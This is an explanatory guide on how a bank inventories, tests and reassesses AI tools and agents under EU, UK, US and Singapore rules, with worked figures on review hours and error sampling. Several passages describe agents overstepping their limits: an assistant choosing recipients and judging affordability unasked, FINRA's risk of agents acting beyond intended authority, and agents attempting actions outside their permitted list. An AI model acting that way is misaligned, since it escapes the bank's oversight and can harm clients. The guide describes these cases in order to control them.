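Suppose the bank has approved a research assistant that finds broker reports in its library and summarises them for analysts. An adviser then asks it for "a friendlier version for a client", and a loan officer later uploads applicants' bank statements and asks whether anything looks worrying. The software hasn't changed, but conduct rules apply to what the adviser sends the client, and the loan officer may have given the assistant a high-risk purpose, which could make the bank its provider.

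Usage logs show who uses the assistant. If the tool is meant for analysts, fourteen accounts from the lending department are an obvious warning, but the log looks the same as before when an analyst starts using the tool to write to clients. Words in the prompts, such as "Dear" or "affordability", give more information about the task. If a loan officer uploads a file and types "summarise this", the type of file is more useful than the prompt.

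Where the output goes is the best sign that it has a new reader. Many banks can record when staff copy text from one program into another. If 1% of the assistant's summaries went into outgoing emails in its first month and 12% do now, someone should read a few of those emails. The bank can also search sent letters for long runs of words that match the assistant's logged output. Neither check will detect an adviser who rewrites the draft thoroughly.

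Combining these signs saves reading time but misses more of the relevant prompts. Suppose staff enter 20,000 prompts a week and 100 of them concern loan applicants. A word search flags 480 prompts, including 80 of the 100, so reviewers find one relevant prompt for every six they read. If they read only the flagged prompts whose output ended up in a loan file, they might read 75 and find 60 of the 100. The bank could run the combined search every week and the word search alone every few months.

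The prompt and output logs that FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) suggests keeping would work for these checks. They contain clients' details and show how individual employees work, so the bank should limit who can read them and for how long. In some countries it will have to involve staff representatives first.

Some shifts are hard to classify even when the bank has seen them. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE, describes personnel staff who still rank job candidates by hand but use a general assistant to summarise CVs. Some then ask it to compare candidates' skills and degrees. Schnurr finds it unclear whether such comparisons are close enough to recruitment to make the employer the provider of a high-risk system, and warns that a low threshold would catch a great many ordinary users. Until the Commission settles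 the point, the bank could draw its own line at comparisons, because comparing candidates is very close to evaluating them. That line isn't perfect, since a summary that omits a qualification can also keep someone from getting an interview.

Once the bank has found an unapproved use, it can respond with access rights, technical limits or training. Access rights work best for data the assistant fetches itself. If lending staff have no account and the assistant can't open loan folders, using it for lending takes deliberate effort. Mondaq's *Singapore's agentic AI framework* describes the same principle of "least privilege" for AI agents, where each agent gets only the access its task needs. But access rights don't stop an adviser with a legitimate account from pasting in a client's letter.

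Some technical limits work better than others. A filter that refuses any prompt containing "loan applicant" will also block an analyst summarising a report on Irish mortgage lending, and a loan officer can evade it by writing "customer" instead. Switching off file uploads is cruder but harder to evade.

Training costs little and can cover situations that no engineer thought of, but people forget it, particularly when they are behind with their work. "Use AI responsibly" won't help a loan officer with 40 files on the desk, but a specific instruction might, such as "Put nothing about an applicant into this tool, and ask this person if you need something that can read statements."

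The bank should normally fix access first, then train staff on what they could still paste in, and reserve filters for uses where a single mistake would do serious harm. If dozens of people have changed how they use the model in the same way, they have probably found something useful, so the bank should assess it as a new use case rather than simply ban it.

### When the supplier changes the model

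The best-known early evidence that a model's answers can change under the same name is the July 2023 paper *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou put the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-4. Asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime, the March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%. The share of programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

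Narayanan and Kapoor, who also wrote the essay on model-level safety, objected that all 500 numbers were prime. The March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "not prime", so neither was testing whether the number was prime. Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers to the test and reported accuracy of 84% for the March version and 51% for the June version. The code result had a similar explanation. The June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running directly, and the researchers hadn't checked whether the code was correct.

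The study therefore measured a change in behaviour more than a loss of ability, so it is poor evidence that GPT-4 was getting worse, although many people read it that way at the time. It is still a good warning for a bank. If another program at the bank expects the model's answers in a certain format, a change of format will break that program whether or not the model has become less able.

Answers can also vary when the version stays the same. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, tested five models on three financial tasks: answering questions from US company filings, writing structured client summaries and turning questions into database queries. They used two settings of temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is, and ran each combination 16 times, for 480 runs in all.

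At temperature zero, where a model should always choose its most likely next word, two small models gave identical output in every run. On the questions about filings, output was identical in 75% of runs for a model with 70 billion parameters, 56% for another model, and only 12.5% (2 of 16 runs) for the largest, GPT-OSS-120B. With so few runs, the true figure for GPT-OSS-120B could be anywhere from 3.5% to 36%. At a slightly higher temperature, consistency on the filings questions fell to between 25% and 75%, while output on the database queries stayed stable.

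Khatchadourian and Franco's evidence doesn't justify their conclusion that small models suit regulated work better, or their label of "non-compliant" for the largest one. Two outputs counted as identical only if every character matched, so a harmless change of wording lowered the score as much as a wrong figure did, and a model that made the same mistake 16 times would have scored 100%. Both researchers work at IBM, which makes one of the two models that scored perfectly. With only five models, none of them a leading model today, they also can't separate the effect of size from the models' other differences.

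Financial rules don't generally require identical wording either. Two clients who get the same correct advice in different words have no complaint, but an applicant who gets a worse credit rating than someone with the same finances does. So the bank should measure consistency in whatever matters for the use, such as the rating, the figures or the recommended fund. Bakshi and colleagues saw small shifts in recommended portfolios when they repeated a request, and even shifts that small could push a client who is near a limit over it.

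Part of this variation comes from the supplier's servers, which process many customers' requests together. The size of the batch can slightly alter the calculations and change which of two almost equally likely words the model chooses. Khatchadourian and Franco cite a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which a large model at temperature zero gave 80 different answers to 1,000 identical requests.

### Pinning, testing and notice

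Version pinning directs requests to one dated version of a model, so that a new release doesn't take over automatically and the bank has time to test it. Pinning doesn't prevent changes to the servers that run the model. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that a fault in the software that selects each word had caused odd output from Claude at certain batch sizes, and pinning would not have protected a customer from that kind of fault. Pinning also doesn't cover the vendor's instructions, filters and search tools, which the vendor can change separately. Finished products often don't offer pinning, and every pinned version is eventually retired.

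A regression test runs a fixed set of old cases through the new version and compares the results with the old version's. The bank should compare them case by case, because totals can hide new errors. If each version gets 190 of 200 letters right, the new one may still fail on ten letters that the old one got right.

Suppose instead that the total falls from 190 to 180, because 4 letters improve and 14 get worse. If the versions were equally good, each of the 18 letters would be as likely to improve as to get worse, and the chance of 14 or more getting worse would be only about 1.5%. The bank therefore has good reason to think the new version is worse at this task. It should also run the old version twice and compare the results. If the two runs disagree on a dozen letters, a single new failure is weak evidence that the new version is worse, and the bank needs several runs per letter.

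A regression test covers only the cases in its test set. If staff have moved from fund letters to pension letters since the bank built that set, the test will pass without checking any pension letters. It can also miss rare faults, just as a small sample of prompts can miss a rare task.

A notice clause obliges the supplier to warn the bank before a change. The time the bank has to prepare matters more than the total notice period. In 2025, Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. If a software vendor spends 30 of those days adapting its product, the bank has 30 left, which is too few if it needs six weeks for tests and a committee meeting. The bank's contract with the vendor therefore needs its own notice period. The contract should also list the changes that require notice, including new filters and new instructions, because the term "material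 changes" lets the supplier decide what is material. The supplier can't warn the bank about a fault it hasn't noticed, so the bank should also run a few dozen test cases every week on its most important uses.

Good records help after something has gone wrong. Khatchadourian and Franco logged each run's model, software versions, settings and source documents so that someone could replay the run months later. A bank can do this only until the supplier retires the model. After that, the stored output is the only proof of what a client received.

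### When the system gains tools or autonomy

An inventory of use cases depends on someone at the bank deciding what each tool is for. Suppose the bank connects the research assistant to the client database and the mail system, and an adviser tells it to "keep my clients informed about their holdings". The assistant may then read client files, choose whom to write to, draft letters and follow up with people who don't reply. Choosing recipients may involve judging who can afford to invest more, even though the adviser never asked for that and the inventory still lists the assistant's use as "summarising research".

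FINRA has noticed the same problem at US brokers. Its oversight report lists the risk that an agent goes beyond the scope and authority its user intended, and suggests supervision specific to the type of agent. Ruppert's post *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, which creates no new rules, sorts the agents that FINRA's members are exploring into six types. Some types have a fairly settled job, such as detecting fraud, writing software or executing trades. But process automation agents are described as adapting workflows and coordinating actions across several systems, which would fit almost any office work. A firm that copied that description into its inventory would know little about what the agent does.

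One remedy is to list the actions an agent may take instead of the purposes it may serve, which makes the limits enforceable by software but doesn't determine the legal classification, because that depends on purpose. Software can enforce "may read the research library, may save drafts, may not send email", but not "may only be used for research". The same permitted actions can serve very different purposes. An agent that may read a file and save a note can summarise a broker's report or rate a loan applicant.

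Combinations of permitted actions also cause trouble. An agent with 12 permitted actions can arrange them into 12⁵, or nearly 250,000, different five-step sequences, too many to review in advance. The bank therefore needs both a purpose in the inventory entry and a list of permitted actions for each deployment. The purpose determines which rules apply and the worst harm that could result, and the list keeps the agent close to that purpose. When the two don't match, for example because a permitted action serves a purpose nobody approved, the bank depends on the logs.

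### What regulators proposed in 2026

Singapore has the most detailed proposal. On 3 July, MAS and a group of financial and technology companies published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a framework that puts a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes its four parts. If an agent at the bank wanted to send a client a letter recommending Norvia, they would work roughly like this:

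1. The identity check confirms that the agent is on the bank's register.
2. The controls repository, a rulebook that the bank configures, supplies the rules for such letters, for example that the client must have a current suitability assessment.
3. The disposition engine compares the letter with those rules and chooses one of four outcomes: deny, escalate, execute automatically or observe. Here it escalates the letter to an adviser.
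4. The audit log records the decision in a form that nobody can alter unnoticed.

This enforces a list of actions and their conditions by checking each action as it comes up, so the bank doesn't have to foresee every sequence. But a rule can only confirm that a suitability assessment is on file, not that the letter fits it. Escalation also takes staff time. If agents propose 500 actions a day and a fifth go to an adviser for three minutes each, that is five hours of reading a day, and tired reviewers may approve actions they should reject.

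Fintech News Singapore reports that SAFR is aimed at agents that can act on their own, for example by making payments or approving credit, and not at those that only produce recommendations for people to review. A bank can't rely on SAFR alone, because a bad recommendation can also hurt a client who follows it. SAFR also isn't binding. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) says that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and doesn't indicate what future guidance will contain.

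MAS went further in November, when its managing director, Chia Der Jiun, called for an agent's instructions to specify its permitted actions, limits and conditions, and for stronger controls on agents with more discretion and impact (Goh, 2026, *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details*). MAS will also test agents in corporate treasury and payments. It plans a protocol that would let a bank check the identity, authority and mandate of a customer's agent (Tan, 2026, *MAS to develop Know Your Agent protocol for finance*). Customers' agents affect the bank's inventory too. The bank may have approved its chatbot for conversations with people, but a customer's agent could ask it 200 questions in a minute and trade on the answers.

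British proposals focus on how much people delegate to AI. The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) expects AI to start transactions and carry out decisions within agreed parameters. According to TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*, the review describes five roles, which start with people using AI as a simple tool and move towards people only setting boundaries, granting permissions and overseeing results. A bank could record the role for each use in its inventory and reassess the use whenever the role changes. A&O Shearman expects the FCA to clarify how its senior manager and consumer rules apply to autonomous AI.

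The banks' own practice seems to be heading the same way. JPMorganChase's *Securing agentic AI* argues that checks made while building an agent still matter, but that controls must also work when the agent acts.

### Substantial modification under the AI Act

For high-risk systems, the EU has a legal test for when a change requires a fresh assessment. Before selling such a system, the provider carries out a conformity assessment, which establishes that the system meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 3(23), a later change is a substantial modification if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in that assessment and it has either of these effects:

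- it affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements
- it modifies the intended purpose that the provider assessed

The law then treats the product as a new system that needs a new conformity assessment. General EU guidance on product rules lets a company reuse test results for anything the change didn't affect. If the bank made the change, it takes over as provider. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the provider set out in advance and documented don't require a new assessment.

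Schnurr tests the definition on a retailer that bought a product for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs.

| Change | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The retailer also ranks current staff for promotion, using attendance data and a new video analysis feature | Likely, unless the first assessment covered it |
| It uses the product for every vacancy and not only entry-level ones | Unclear, because the purpose is wider but is still recruitment |
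| It regularly retrains the product on the last twelve months of applications | Depends on whether the provider planned for this and how results shift between groups |
| It changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist | Unclear, because the risk may change although the code and training data don't |
| The vendor replaces the language model with a newer version | Depends on what the first assessment allowed for |

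Vendors have a reason to write the first assessment broadly because it decides so many of these cases. A vendor that planned for "newer versions of the same model, if accuracy stays above a stated level for every group" could replace the model without repeating the assessment. This is good for the bank if the stated level is strict. The bank should ask to see the list of planned changes before it buys.

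Reassessment is harder when one system relies on another's output. In another of Schnurr's examples, a routine update makes a hospital's risk-scoring system more accurate for elderly patients. Two other systems use its scores, but their makers tested them on the old scores, so both may now work less well even though neither has changed. The same can happen to a credit scorecard that gets its income figures from a payslip reader, so the bank should retest the scorecard when the payslip reader changes, even if the change is an improvement.

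Small updates can also add up. Suppose each update to the credit product is allowed to change the approval rate by up to one percentage point. Five updates could then lower the rate from 62% to 57% without any of them exceeding the limit. If 20,000 people apply in a year, that is 1,000 more refusals. Schnurr suggests that regulators consider checking periodically whether a series of minor updates has become a substantial modification, while noting the extra work. The bank can do this itself with little effort by comparing each version with the one it first approved as well as with the previous one.

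The test suits general-purpose assistants and agents least. Unless they are high-risk, they have had no conformity assessment, so there is no baseline to compare a change with. Schnurr also considers the rule on changed purposes ill-suited to an agent that moves into a high-risk task without anyone deciding that it should. Schnurr asks the Commission for criteria, worked examples and a reading narrow enough that companies don't put off improvements. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series the paper belongs to, and all three would gain from a narrow reading, though Schnurr takes sole responsibility for the views. The request for examples is reasonable regardless of those companies' interests. Until the Commission provides them, the bank has to use its own inventory entry as the baseline for its assistants, which is another reason to fill in the boundaries field.

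### Which events reopen an approval

Whether a use should stop during a reassessment depends on how much harm it could do in the meantime and whether the bank can do the work another way. Often the bank can hold back the change and let the approved use continue. In the table, "model owner" means whoever keeps the bank's record for a model, and "system owner" means whoever keeps its record for a system.

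| Event | Level to reassess | Who decides | Does use stop meanwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A team starts using an approved tool on clients or applicants | Use case, as a new entry | AI risk committee, with legal advice | The new use stops and the approved one continues |
| Output starts to appear in client emails or loan files | Use case | Use-case owner, within days | Sending or filing it stops until someone has read a sample |
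| The supplier announces a new version | Model, then every linked use | Model owner for general tests, each use-case owner for the task | No, the old version stays until the tests pass |
| The supplier has changed the version without notice | Model and high-impact uses first | Model owner | High-impact uses switch to a fallback, others continue |
| The supplier retires a version and the replacement fails a test | Each use that fails | Use-case owner | Yes, from the retirement date |
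| A vendor replaces the model inside a high-risk system | System, then use case | Vendor on substantial modification, bank on continued use | Yes, unless the vendor shows that its assessment covers the change |
| The system gets a new data source that it can only read | System and deployment | System owner, with security staff | No, but the source stays off |
| The system gets a tool that can send, pay or change records | System and every linked use | AI risk committee | No, but the tool stays off |
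| An agent tries an action outside its list | Deployment | Use-case owner | The agent stops if the action went through or it keeps trying |
| Small updates together exceed the limit set at approval | System and use case | Someone independent of the use-case owner | Only if accuracy or fairness is now below the approved minimum |
| The bank opens the use to a new country or group of clients | Deployment | Compliance department | No, but the new group waits |

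## A worked example: one model and five uses at a bank

Suppose the bank runs its licensed model inside five systems. It built the research assistant and the client chatbot itself, and it bought the letter-drafting assistant, the credit product and the CV screener from vendors. The research assistant and the CV screener each run in Dublin and Frankfurt, the chatbot runs in Ireland and Germany, and the other two run only in Ireland. That makes eight deployments. The hours, volumes and error rates here are all illustrative, and a real firm should use its own.

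### Which duties each use triggers

The developer's duties for the model are the same in every row, so the table leaves them out. The high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027.

| Use | Class under the AI Act | AI notice | Rules on the bank's activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research summaries for analysts | Not high-risk | None, if the analysts are trained and know it's AI | General systems and controls |
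| Adviser letters | Not high-risk | None, if an adviser really reviews and sends each letter | Fair communication, suitability, records |
| Client chatbot | Not high-risk | In the conversation, probably with reminders | Fair communication, and suitability once an answer becomes advice |
| Consumer credit assessment | High-risk | Applicants learn that the bank uses the system in decisions about them | Consumer lending rules |
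| CV screening | High-risk | The same, for job applicants | No financial conduct rules, but employment and discrimination law |

The first two entries in the notice column depend on what the bank's staff do. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), an internal assistant needs no notice if its users are properly trained and aware that they are using AI. The bank should therefore keep its analysts' training records. Client letters fall outside the rule because the client deals with the adviser. The Commission accepts this only if a person has properly reviewed the text and sent it, and an adviser who sends 40 drafts in ten minutes has hardly had time to review them.

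The chatbot's notice has to appear where the client will see it. A line in the terms and conditions isn't enough, and neither is calling the chatbot an "assistant". One prominent notice at the start is usually enough, but the European Commission considers reminders likely to be necessary where people are more easily misled, for example in financial advice and complaints handling. The chatbot must also say that it is AI when a client asks. Because the bank built the chatbot, it is the provider and would pay any fine. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

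The European Commission's *Essential Services* page explains that the chatbot can take complaints about refused loans without becoming high-risk, provided it doesn't reassess the applicant's creditworthiness. Complaints handling therefore stays outside the Act's high-risk list, even though another part of the Act calls for more reminders there.

Lending has its own rules on top of the AI Act. Under the EU's 2023 consumer credit directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, an applicant can ask for a person to review an assessment that involved automated processing of personal data. The bank needs loan officers to do these reviews, whatever the vendor's product can do.

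The CV screener is high-risk because it ranks applicants. The European Commission would exempt a tool that only sorted CVs into a searchable database or booked interviews, so the bank could avoid the high-risk duties by limiting the tool to those tasks. If the bank keeps the ranking, it has to find out whether the ranking disadvantages some groups, which may require data on ethnicity or health. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the July amendments widened the legal basis for using such data to detect bias, which had previously covered only providers of high-risk systems. The use must still be strictly necessary, and the bank has to consider synthetic or less sensitive data first.

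The AI Act and the conduct rules rank the five uses differently. The Act is strictest on credit assessment and CV screening, and least strict on adviser letters and research summaries. The conduct rules are strictest on letters and the chatbot, and don't cover CV screening. A bank that assigned its reviewers by AI Act class would leave the letters almost unchecked, while a compliance team that looked only at conduct rules would miss the CV screener. For each use, the bank should take the stricter regime's requirements as the minimum, and then rate the harm separately.

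The five uses share a model but are better kept in separate systems. If the bank built a single assistant for all five, the whole assistant, including its research summaries, would be high-risk, as the law firm William Fry notes in *High risk AI in financial services*.

### How many hours the assessments take

Suppose the bank needs 200 hours to assess the model, 60 hours to assess each use and 15 hours to check each deployment. If it does each piece of work once, at its own level, the total is:

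200 + (5 × 60) + (8 × 15) = 620 hours

If it repeats everything for every deployment, the total is:

8 × (200 + 60 + 15) = 2,200 hours

The difference is 1,580 hours. The bank saves 1,400 of these by assessing the model once instead of eight times, and 180 by not repeating three use assessments. It does all eight local checks either way, so they don't affect the difference.

| What changes | Layered | Repeated | Ratio |
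|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 620 | 2,200 | 3.5 |
| The model assessment takes only 40 hours | 460 | 920 | 2.0 |
| Each deployment check takes 100 hours | 1,300 | 2,880 | 2.2 |
| Each use has only one deployment | 575 | 1,375 | 2.4 |
| All three of these changes at once | 840 | 1,000 | 1.2 |
| The five uses have 30 deployments | 950 | 8,250 | 8.7 |

Layering does little for a small firm with one installation per use and a lot of local work, but it helps a large group a great deal, and increasingly so as the group grows. For example, if the bank later opened its German lending website, where it relies more heavily on the output, adding one use and one deployment would take 75 hours instead of 275.

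The 2,200 hours is something of a worst case, because few banks would assess the same model eight times. More commonly, each department assesses the model for its own use, which would take 5 × (200 + 60) + (8 × 15), or 1,420 hours. Layering still saves more than half of those hours.

Layering saves hours, but an error in the single model assessment affects all eight deployments. Five departments assessing the model separately might have caught the error, although they would probably have read the same supplier documents and missed the same things. The bank could use 50 of the hours it saves to have someone who didn't do the assessment repeat the most important tests.

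### Where the errors go

Suppose the research assistant and the chatbot each produce 20,000 outputs a month, and 2% of them contain a material error, meaning one that could change the reader's decision. Each system then makes 400 material errors a month.

Analysts who know the companies catch 90% of the 400 errors in their summaries, so 40 pass into the bank's internal work. Nobody reviews the chatbot's answers before clients see them, so all 400 of its errors reach clients. That is ten times as many as in the summaries, even though both uses have the same model and error rate.

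Some of the 40 errors that analysts miss also leave the bank. If advisers reuse one summary in twenty, about two faulty summaries a month end up in draft letters. The bank is also less likely to have measured the 90% catch rate than any other figure here. If hurried analysts catch only 60% of errors, 160 get through.

To be safe, a bank might require a second person to check every output. At three minutes each, checking 20,000 outputs a month takes 1,000 hours, or the full working time of about seven people. If these reviewers also catch 90% of the errors, they stop 360 of the chatbot's errors, or one for about every 2.8 hours of review. In the analysts' summaries, they stop 36 of the 40 errors that remain, or one for about every 28 hours. They may catch fewer, since the errors the analysts missed are probably harder to see.

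Applying the rule to both systems would take 2,000 hours a month, half of them spent on text that an expert has already read. Within two months, those unnecessary hours would exceed the 1,580 hours that the layered assessments saved.

Three minutes would also be too short to review a loan application. If the bank receives 1,700 applications a month, a 2% error rate means 34 faulty assessments. That is far fewer than 400, but each one could deprive somebody of a loan or leave them with a debt they can't repay. At 15 minutes each, officers need 425 hours a month to review the applications, which is a much better use of their time than rereading research summaries.

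Even for the chatbot, checking every answer may not be practical, because clients expect a reply in seconds. Hong Kong's regulator expects such checks for high-risk uses, so a bank with clients there would need enough staff to do them or a narrower chatbot. Elsewhere the bank could send only the riskiest questions to a person. If 3,000 of the 20,000 answers discuss a specific investment and contain 150 of the errors, reviewing those answers takes 150 hours and stops about 135 errors. The other 265 still reach clients. Many of these will concern fees or forms, and the bank can prevent some of the fee errors by having the chatbot copy figures from the current price list.

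The bank also has to keep checking after launch. CMS's *ESMA issues first formal guidance on use of AI* reports that ESMA wants firms to run later checks often enough on any process that uses AI to give clients information.

### How many answers to test

Suppose a tester marks a random sample of answers and finds no material errors. The true error rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of getting n clean answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%, and a simple approximation is:

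Upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ n

So 300 clean answers support an error rate below 1%, and 3,000 support a rate below 0.1%. At 20,000 answers a month, an error rate just under 1% still means almost 200 clients get a wrong answer each month, and a rate just under 0.1% means almost 20 do.

If a product specialist needs ten minutes to mark an answer properly, a sample of 300 answers takes 50 hours, which just fits into the 60 hours for assessing a use. A sample of 3,000 takes 500 hours. A bank can justify spending 500 hours on a chatbot that talks about people's savings, but hardly on one that helps analysts decide what to read.

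The formula works only when the tester finds no errors. A chatbot with a true error rate of 2% would make about six errors in 300 answers, with roughly a 0.2% chance of making none. If the tester finds one error, the bank needs about 475 answers to support an error rate below 1%. The bank must not correct that answer and then count the rest as an error-free sample.

The answers also have to be independent. If the tester writes 30 questions and rewords each one ten times, the sample is closer to 30 than to 300, because a chatbot that answers one version correctly will probably answer the others correctly too. Drawing questions at random from the log avoids most of this problem.

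For the same reason, analysts' questions can't replace clients' questions in the sample. The bound applies only to the kind of question sampled, and the two groups ask different kinds. For example, an analyst types "List the main risks in the broker's report on Norvia, with page numbers", while a client types "is norvia safe".

Suppose the tool gets 0.5% of precise questions wrong and 8% of vague ones. If 95% of analysts' questions are precise, their error rate is:

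(0.95 × 0.5%) + (0.05 × 8%) ≈ 0.9%

If only 40% of clients' questions are precise, theirs is:

(0.40 × 0.5%) + (0.60 × 8%) = 5%

Reweighting the analysts' results to match the clients' mix of questions would give an imprecise estimate, because a sample of 300 analysts' questions would contain only about 15 vague ones. Even if the model answered all 15 correctly, its error rate on vague questions could be as high as 18%. The marking standard also changes, because a summary that leaves out a risk the analyst already knows about may be perfectly good for the analyst but could mislead a client.

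### Opening the research tool to clients

After its analysts have used the research assistant successfully for a year, the bank decides to let clients use it too. The engineers only have to add a login page. The model, the instructions and the library of broker reports stay the same.

The tool's class under the AI Act stays the same as well, because Annex III doesn't list investment research or advice. A bank that tracked only AI Act classes would have no reason to reassess the tool. But conduct rules now apply to what the tool tells clients, and the bank can no longer argue that it is obvious to users that they are dealing with AI. The European Commission rules out that argument for systems open to consumers who may include vulnerable people.

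The bank built this tool, so it has to add the notice itself. It could also have to do so for a tool it bought. The Commission considers a company the provider of a new system if it modifies another provider's generative system, for instance with new training data, and puts it into service under its own name.

The greatest loss is the control that the analysts provided, which no inventory field shows directly. An analyst could open the Norvia report and find the five-year condition that the summary left out. Most clients won't do that, and many won't have access to the report.

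| Record or control | Why the old one fails | What the bank has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory entry | The purpose and the people affected are different | Write a new entry and leave the analysts' entry as it is |
| Risk rating | A wrong answer can now cost a client their savings | Rate the use afresh, before counting any controls |
| Legal review | It covered internal work only | Decide for each country whether the tool may give advice |
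| Contracts | Brokers may have licensed their reports for internal use | Buy wider rights, and check the model's usage policy |
| Library access | Clients could retrieve drafts and internal notes | Restrict the tool to research that clients may see |
| Security tests | Testers assumed that users were employees | Test with hostile users, and check that clients can't see each other's data |
| Accuracy tests | The sample came from analysts | Draw a new sample and mark it by what a client needs to know |
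| Human review | No expert reads the answer first | Refer requests for advice to an adviser |
| Client information | Analysts learned about the tool in training | Add the AI notice and a plain explanation |
| Records | The log shows only what analysts asked | Keep each conversation so that the bank can answer a complaint |
| Shut-off | One switch stops the tool for everybody | Add a switch for clients only, and a phone line to advisers |

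The AI notice alone won't meet ESMA's expectations. According to Taylor Wessing's *Key regulatory considerations for EU investment firms* (2024), firms have to tell clients how they use AI in the service, without technical language that would confuse an ordinary investor. "This tool summarises brokers' reports and may leave out important risks, and nobody at the bank checks its answers first" would help a client more than a paragraph about language models.

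The bank doesn't have to repeat its 200-hour assessment of the model, as long as the version is the same and the assessment didn't assume expert users. Its checks on the developer's finances and data centres also remain valid. On the earlier figures, one new use with deployments in Ireland and Germany would take 60 + (2 × 15), or 90 hours. That is probably too low here, because marking 300 client questions would take up most of that time and the German deployment needs its own sample.

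Before launch, the bank has no live client questions to sample. It can start with questions that clients have already sent to advisers, with personal details removed, and then run a pilot in which an adviser reads every answer before the client sees it. Checking 300 answers at three minutes each takes 15 hours, though this quick check doesn't replace the specialist's marking. If the adviser reviews each answer and sends it personally, the pilot may not legally need the AI notice. The bank should show it anyway, because clients may word their questions differently when they know a machine will answer, and the bank needs to test questions worded that way.
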